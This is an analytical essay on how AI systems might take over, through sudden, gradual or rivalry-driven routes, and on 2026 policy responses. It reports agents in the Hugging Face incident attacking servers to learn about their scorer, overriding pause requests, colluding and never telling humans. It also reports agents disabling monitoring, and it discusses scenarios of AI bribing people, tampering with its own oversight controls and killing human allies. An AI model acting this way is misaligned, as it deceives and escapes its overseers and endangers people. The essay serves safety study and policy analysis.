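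The agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours they found a way to produce the hidden data without using the flaw, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got it. They hoped Hugging Face's servers held clues about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 showed interest in helping their peers or the group. An AI model classified these motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

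The agents' teamwork was impressive in places. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. When other agents pressed one of these volunteers to end its run early for the group's benefit, it still had a large budget, but it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators noticed no agents that took from the group while avoiding shared work.

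Elsewhere, the agents worked together poorly. They overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but at least one agent then obeyed a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents also took on each other's goals, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists among the causes of the incident. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Sometimes agents did heed objections. When one asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

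None of the agents told a human about the attack, though hundreds knew it was outside their task and some called it unethical. Human conspiracies of this size often fail because someone talks, but the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six agents that had even considered telling a human.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, added that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised contact resulted from training agents to work in teams. Better training might therefore reduce such contact.

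### Cooperation across a front line

AI systems that served rival states would find it harder to cooperate than the agents in the attack did. About 95% of those agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped most of them, so they had little reason to compete. They also shared a computer system. An American targeting system and a Chinese one would come from different makers and have no obvious way to communicate, and each system's users would want the other side to lose.

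The incident is therefore more worrying for a single government than for two enemies. An army might use copies of one model to write intelligence reports, plan supplies and check the other copies for disloyalty. Its officers may think they have three independent systems, but the copies could be more likely to help each other than to report each other.

The spread of goals between agents might also matter when their states are at war. If a message from a stranger can change an agent's goals, one state's AI system might win over an enemy state's. But a human spy agency could use the same weakness, and the converted system would then work for the agency's government rather than for AI systems in general.

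*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, describes AI systems from rival countries cooperating fully. In one of its two endings, the United States and China both rely on misaligned AI systems and come close to war. The AI systems negotiate a peace treaty, and each government agrees to replace its AI with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to enforce it. The two AI systems secretly design this successor to serve a compromise between their own goals. In the other ending, the American system is loyal, and the misaligned Chinese system makes a deal with it at the Chinese government's expense.

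The successor matters because neither AI system has to trust the other's promises if both can inspect the machine that will carry them out. That would require reading another system's goals from its design, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The signatures in July proved only who had sent a message, not whether the sender would keep its promises.

The scenario also complicates one of the warning signs described earlier, an adviser that rejects every peace offer. A misaligned adviser might instead recommend peace because it had made a deal with the other side's adviser, so a government couldn't judge its adviser's loyalty from the recommendation alone.

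In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes a slower way for AI systems to learn to act together. They might start with strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research, then set up forces to protect each other. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. To keep AI systems as uncoordinated as the mob, Goldstein suggests building them in many different ways and giving each a strong loyalty to an existing state. Such loyalty would prevent a takeover by either route if it were real, but feigned loyalty would be dangerous because a government at war would trust a seemingly loyal system with more.

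### Changing an opinion and winning loyalty

AI systems are already better than expert persuaders at changing strangers' opinions in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters spent about eight paid hours on research.

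| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems won largely by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also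 found facts to be the main means of persuasion, and conflicting results on whether tailoring a message to the reader helps. An AI adviser that wrote all of a minister's briefings would have this advantage in volume every day.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

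When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also become undetectable.

People would need much more commitment to guard a data centre against their own army than to warm to a policy in an experiment. Participants in these experiments risked no more than £1, and none had a brother or a commanding officer arguing the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that AI might not outdo people whom the audience already trusts. But an AI adviser that had kept a platoon alive for a year might have earned that kind of trust. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

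AI systems might not need to be very persuasive to find allies, though. Tlaxcala sided with Cortés because it feared Tenochtitlan, and the AI systems in Shulman's account win over weaker countries with technology and protection. Persuasion could still help, for example by convincing a frightened president that the offer was sincere. But the president's generals could ask a different AI system to argue the opposite, and it might be just as convincing.

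### Why a bargain might fail

Most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this fact to ask why wars happen. In his model, two sides dispute a fixed stake, and each can fight for all of it, at a cost, or accept a share. Some division is always better for both than fighting, so war between rational sides needs a further explanation. Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's.

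One explanation is that the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the stake. If people think they have an 80% chance of winning, they expect to get 0.64 of the stake from a war and will refuse any smaller share. If the AI systems put their own chance at 60%, they will demand at least 0.48. The two demands add up to 1.12, more than there is to divide.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems. Nobody can convert an AI system's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Each side would also have reason to bluff. Many people might not think of bargaining, because they assume AI systems will always obey.

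The other explanation is that one side can't trust the other to keep a deal. This can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. In an example with invented numbers, people and AI systems dispute a stake worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would settle both years, and each side would lose 0.1 a year from it. People have a 70% chance of winning now, but this will fall to 20% by next year because AI is improving.

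| Choice for people | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Accept the best believable peace | 1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.1 |

The AI systems can give people all of this year's stake. Next year, people will be able to get only 0.1 by fighting, so the AI systems will have no reason to leave them more than that. The AI systems could promise more now, but people have no reason to believe them. People therefore attack, even though peace would give the AI systems 0.9 in total and war gives them only 0.4. If the AI systems could bind themselves to leave people 0.3 next year, people would get 1.3 in total and there would be no war.

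A smaller shift in power would also keep the peace. If people's chance of winning fell only to 40%, they could expect 0.3 next year without any promise, again for a total of 1.3. The danger comes from how much the odds change between bargains, so Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI improves. He adds that some compromises would themselves shift the odds. An AI system that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let it improve itself.

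Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Enemies often hold back at lines both can recognise, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. If AI systems spared a city, humans would have little to spare in return. Humans might also be unable to attack a data centre without killing people nearby.

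The model treats people as a single side, but on the rivalry view they would not act as one. Suppose a small state expects only 0.05 from a human victory, because its stronger neighbours would take the rest. An offer of 0.1 from the AI systems would double that. The same problem of trust remains, since the AI systems will need the state less as they grow stronger. But a government that expects to lose everything to its neighbours may accept anyway. So AI systems might win some human allies even if they could not make peace with humanity as a whole.

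### Striking early or getting rich

Rivalry between AI systems could increase their need for human allies by pushing them to act early. The economist James Miller compares them to Cortés, who might have been wiser to wait for more Spaniards but wanted to conquer Mexico before another Spaniard did. Miller imagines several groups of AI systems gaining power while valuable targets such as data centres are lightly defended. The first group to seize these targets gains an advantage over the others but also starts a war with people, perhaps before it is strong enough to win.

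Like a system that expects people to replace it, such a group may do better to strike early. Suppose it has a 30% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 60% chance that another group will strike first and leave it no chance. Waiting then gives it only a 24% chance of success. Human allies who could raise its chance today from 30% to 45% would be very valuable.

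Miller's argument implies that AI systems that strike too early may well lose. But a system that doubts it can win might use torture to make people submit, which a system sure of victory would have no need to do. Miller thinks AI systems might keep their promises to human allies to earn a reputation for fairness, as the Spaniards gave some of their allies lasting benefits. They would have less reason to do this once they no longer needed anyone's help.

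All this assumes that AI systems want to conquer. Matthew Barnett, who disputed Kokotajlo's reading of the Spanish conquests, expects that even AI systems with alien goals would mostly compromise, trade and obey the law, as people with conflicting aims do now. He thinks no single system is likely to become strong enough to take over, because wealth and power are usually spread among many competitors. He also thinks a system strong enough to win would usually do better by getting rich legally, since war is wasteful and risky, and that it would gain little by defeating people too weak to threaten it. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

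He expected AI systems to get better at coordinating only gradually, which would give people time to react, and he doubted that copies of one system would automatically unite. The Hugging Face incident counts against his second point, because copies of one model united within hours and some gave up their own chances for the others. But those copies were trying to pass a test, and copies that owned property or served different masters might behave more like competitors.

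The claim that trade is better than war also depends on how much the winner of a war would gain. A war that set AI systems back by 50 years might seem a small loss to a system that expected to use the resources of the solar system for millions of years afterwards. Even people with little power could remain a threat to such a system if they could build a new AI system to compete with it.

Law may also protect AI systems less well than Barnett hopes. Suppose they were allowed to own property and within five years held 95% of the world's capital, while people kept the votes, the courts and the police. A government could tax most of that wealth away, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to seize hard power first. This is Goldstein's problem of trust with the roles reversed, since people are now the ones who can't make a believable promise. Barnett acknowledged that a rapid shift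 in power was a more serious worry than the usual arguments for a violent takeover. He wanted governments to give AI systems legal rights early, so that no shared grievance would unite them.

An AI system that relied on trade would still need human allies, and those alliances would still be dangerous. If it got rich legally, it could hire lobbyists, fund political parties and employ millions of people. The people it paid would have the same reasons to defend it as Jedlička's AI-loyalists, but it would not have needed to ask them to betray anyone.

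### A war over AI rule

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a world in which people are already used to working for AI. In their scenario, a strong social taboo stops the most capable systems from acting in public without human consent. Companies get around it by having the systems run businesses from closed facilities, while human employees carry out the systems' instructions outside. The employees find the work demoralising, but the businesses do well and people let the systems decide more and more.

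The takeover begins when a weaker system, built to make entertaining posts for social media, sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company. The employee takes the bribe, partly out of fear, and copies one of the most capable systems for it. The two systems then seize power, which starts the war described earlier between supporters and opponents of AI rule. The staff of the company that built some of the robots, who know better than most people what the machines can do, are among the supporters.

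Critch and Tsimerman put the supporters at more than a few percent of humanity but less than half, but do not explain this range. Even 5% would be about 400 million people, many times the number in the world's armed forces. Most would be untrained and unarmed, so a small number of soldiers and power-station engineers might matter more than the total number of supporters.

The supporters win the war and live pleasantly for a while, entertained by AI systems whose job is to prevent further conflict. Their rulers quietly build enough robots to run an economy without people. The supporters don't notice because they are no longer allowed to investigate security. When the robots are ready, the AI systems kill the supporters too.

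## Whether people would notice and unite in time

In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the people who sided with AI had time to save themselves but didn't notice the danger. The extra time in a slow takeover helps people only if they notice the takeover while they can still stop it, and if enough of them then act together.

### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the danger lose most of their influence over it. This could come years before an AI system governs anyone. He gives three examples:

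- A developer has safely contained a superhuman AI system, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Competitors will soon release their own, and there is too little time to talk them out of it.
- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than safety methods do. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
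- AI that is good at little except persuasion has split the public into hostile camps, and no government will take the risk seriously.

The second example suggests why the extra time in a slow takeover may help less than it seems. In the border war described earlier, the generals could easily have kept AI systems out of command in the first month, when the systems only planned supply routes, but nobody had any evidence against the systems then. A year later the evidence might be good, but the army could no longer fight without them.

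Talk of a single date can also mislead. To use invented numbers, people might have an 80% chance of preventing a takeover if they act this year, and that chance might fall by ten percentage points with each year of delay. Each year would then matter equally, and none would stand out as the point of no return. Kokotajlo allows for a gradual loss like this and adds that it may have already begun.

Shulman thinks people could lose control of AI inside the computers, before any violence begins. He told Patel that an AI system that directs robots to shoot people is doing something its trainers would have penalised, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls are all software, including the programs that adjust a system after feedback and the tools for examining its inner workings. A system that broke into its own servers, or helped to design its successors, could tamper with the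 controls, and people would keep receiving good reports.

Patel compared this with a trick that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, secretly added a back door to the login program. It also copied this hidden behavior into every new compiler it translated, so nobody could find it by reading the source code.

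AI agents have already interfered with the software that monitors them. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI found out, whereas nobody does in Shulman's scenario, but there is no way to count the cases that companies miss. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

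### The case that clumsy attempts would alert people

Shulman's scenario depends on AI systems waiting, but a system that expects to be replaced, or sees a risk of being discovered, may act early. Early attempts would often fail. Engineers would learn from these failures, as Barak argues, and the public would have a reason to care. A slow route should produce many such failures, some involving weapons. If an army's drones kept attacking during a ceasefire, for example, the army would have a strong reason to investigate.

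Scares have brought rivals together before. By August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and had joined Britain in a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this argument to Kokotajlo in a July 2026 interview, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. She said OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face break-in, and asked why developers couldn't keep fixing problems as they arose. Kokotajlo replied that misaligned systems might hide the worst failures, and that repairs take time. Developers might have to start over with a different design more than once, and he thought a few months would be far too short for that.

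War would make failures harder to interpret. If drones ignored a ceasefire, their commanders might first suspect enemy hackers or a broken radio link, and the enemy would probably suspect a deliberate attack. Finding the cause takes a while even in peacetime. About a week after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026, the government could say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools.

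Experts may also disagree about what a failure means. Shulman noted in 2023 that the three best-known founders of deep learning, the method behind current AI, were divided. Geoffrey Hinton was very worried, Yann LeCun was dismissive and Yoshua Bengio was somewhere in between. Officials who cared only about outpacing a rival could listen to whichever expert told them not to worry. A misaligned system's aims might leave no evidence as clear as the photographs American officials had of the missiles in Cuba in 1962.

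### What the warnings of 2026 led to

The Hugging Face break-in was a fairly mild warning, since nobody died. Even so, a state government, national leaders and the United Nations responded to it and other signs of rapid progress within about four months.

| Response in 2026 | What it commits anyone to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House agreement, September | AI executives promised mainly to regulate themselves | A public authority that receives their reports |
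| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments and companies promised shutdown mechanisms, common testing methods and protection for whistleblowers | Deadlines, penalties, and the United States and China |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | Nothing yet, though a judge could order OpenAI to change its practices | A ruling, and any direct effect on other developers |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Nothing; he asked member states to develop a framework within a year | An agreed text |
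| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain promised to seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 | The agreement of the other G20 members |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced AI without the necessary safeguards, and he wants it to give up any profits from those practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. If so, a ruling against OpenAI alone would leave most of the problem in place.

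The Paris Call contains the most detailed promises. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to build ways to shut down the AI models they control, including during training and internal use. That could help with the danger Shulman describes, provided the AI systems can't tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents.

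The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list, from the next day, has nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta are on neither list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

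At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He could only ask for these measures, because member states would have to write the rules and carry them out.

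*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for Britain's proposed compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign in Paris. Both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach them there, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block it.

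President Trump's statements on AI have varied. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The September agreement places no binding obligations on the government, and *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

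It is too early to call this a failure, since the treaty that followed the Cuban crisis took ten months. But AI keeps improving while governments negotiate. If METR's time horizons keep growing at the current rate, then by November 2027, when Guterres's framework is due, they will be about 22 times as long as they were at the time of the break-in. Governments would then still have to implement the framework.

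### Three risks of a race

One might expect rivals to cooperate against a danger that threatens them all. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States and China race to build superintelligence, one country could overtake the other, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI that wins.

War could start through miscalculation. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI ability, so each side might think it would win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already crippled its defences. A government might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen, partly because officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to risk nuclear war over it. But the same disbelief would leave those officials unprepared for a loss of control.

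The danger of losing control gives the rivals a common interest, because an AI system that overthrew the Chinese government would also threaten the American one. Each side therefore has a reason to help make the other's AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

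The fear of being overtaken weakens this common interest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state A has a 60% chance of winning the race and state B has a 40% chance. The chance that the winner loses control of its AI is 10% if A wins and 20% if B wins. A has a safety technique that would cut B's risk to 10%, but the technique would also speed up B's research and raise B's chance of winning to 45%. A values its own victory at 1 and a loss of control by either side at 0.

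| How A values a victory by B | A keeps the technique | A shares it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A shares the technique if it would find a victory by B tolerable, and withholds it if it sees such a victory as almost as bad as losing control. If the technique did not speed up B's research, sharing would be better in both cases. States should therefore find it easiest to share methods that make AI safer without making it more capable.

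Fear of war weakens the common interest in another way. A government that expects an attack will hide where its data centres are and any problems it has had with its AI systems, even though its rival could learn from those problems.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the country could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that the US government would choose to use its lead this way. A three-month lead, roughly today's gap, would also leave little time for safety work.

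### Checking that a rival keeps its word

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China would ban rapid, AI-driven AI research. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. They estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. They think the first monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that monitoring would add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

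Engineers have yet to develop and prove much of this equipment. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would accept the necessary inspections, and warn that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. Governments could not safely leave the checking to AI either. When Patel asked whether AI might help rivals verify each other's intentions, Shulman said it could, but not if hostile systems had already taken over the computers involved.

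An agreement could also make its own collapse more dangerous, because both countries would keep building data centres while it held. A new race might then start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore let each side disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The rival would control a switch to disable some of them. Others would be in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

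The plan puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects the American limits to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

### Which measures help against which route

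| Measure | Sudden takeover | Takeover through human rivalries | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the speed of AI research | Helps most, by slowing the loop of AI improving AI | Gives people more time to test AI advisers | Makes it harder for a company to outgrow its government | Delays it |
| Keep people in command of weapons | Helps little once AI systems can build their own | Helps, unless commanders follow all AI advice | Helps most, because soldiers can refuse orders | Keeps the state dependent on people |
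| Buy AI from several suppliers | Helps little if one system is far ahead | Helps if the systems don't cooperate | Helps, because no one person's AI runs everything | Has little effect |
| Make agreements between rival states | Helps if they cover research | Helps most, by removing the reason to hand over authority | Has little effect | Reduces the pressure to automate |
| Keep several competitors level | Helps, because no system can easily defeat the rest | Makes it more likely | Helps, because other companies' AI can protect the government | May speed it up |

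Limiting research speed does less to prevent a takeover through human rivalries than a sudden one, because AI advisers need only a modest advantage. Human command of weapons is more useful against the gradual kind. The UN talks on autonomous weapons could help preserve that command, but a rule about who fires a missile would not stop a general from accepting every target an AI system proposed.

Keeping competitors level is the clearest case of a measure that makes one route to takeover less likely and another more likely. It prevents the large lead that a sudden takeover by a single system requires, but evenly matched states have the strongest reason to hand authority to AI. According to Shulman, when companies are only months apart, one that holds back gives up the prize and makes the world hardly any safer, because a competitor takes much the same risk.

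Shulman proposed that governments limit all the companies at once, for instance by requiring a safety inspection before any training run much larger than earlier ones. Plan A would also let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, but only under an agreement that stops them from racing. The agreement needs to come first, because competitors who catch up before any limits are in place make the race closer.
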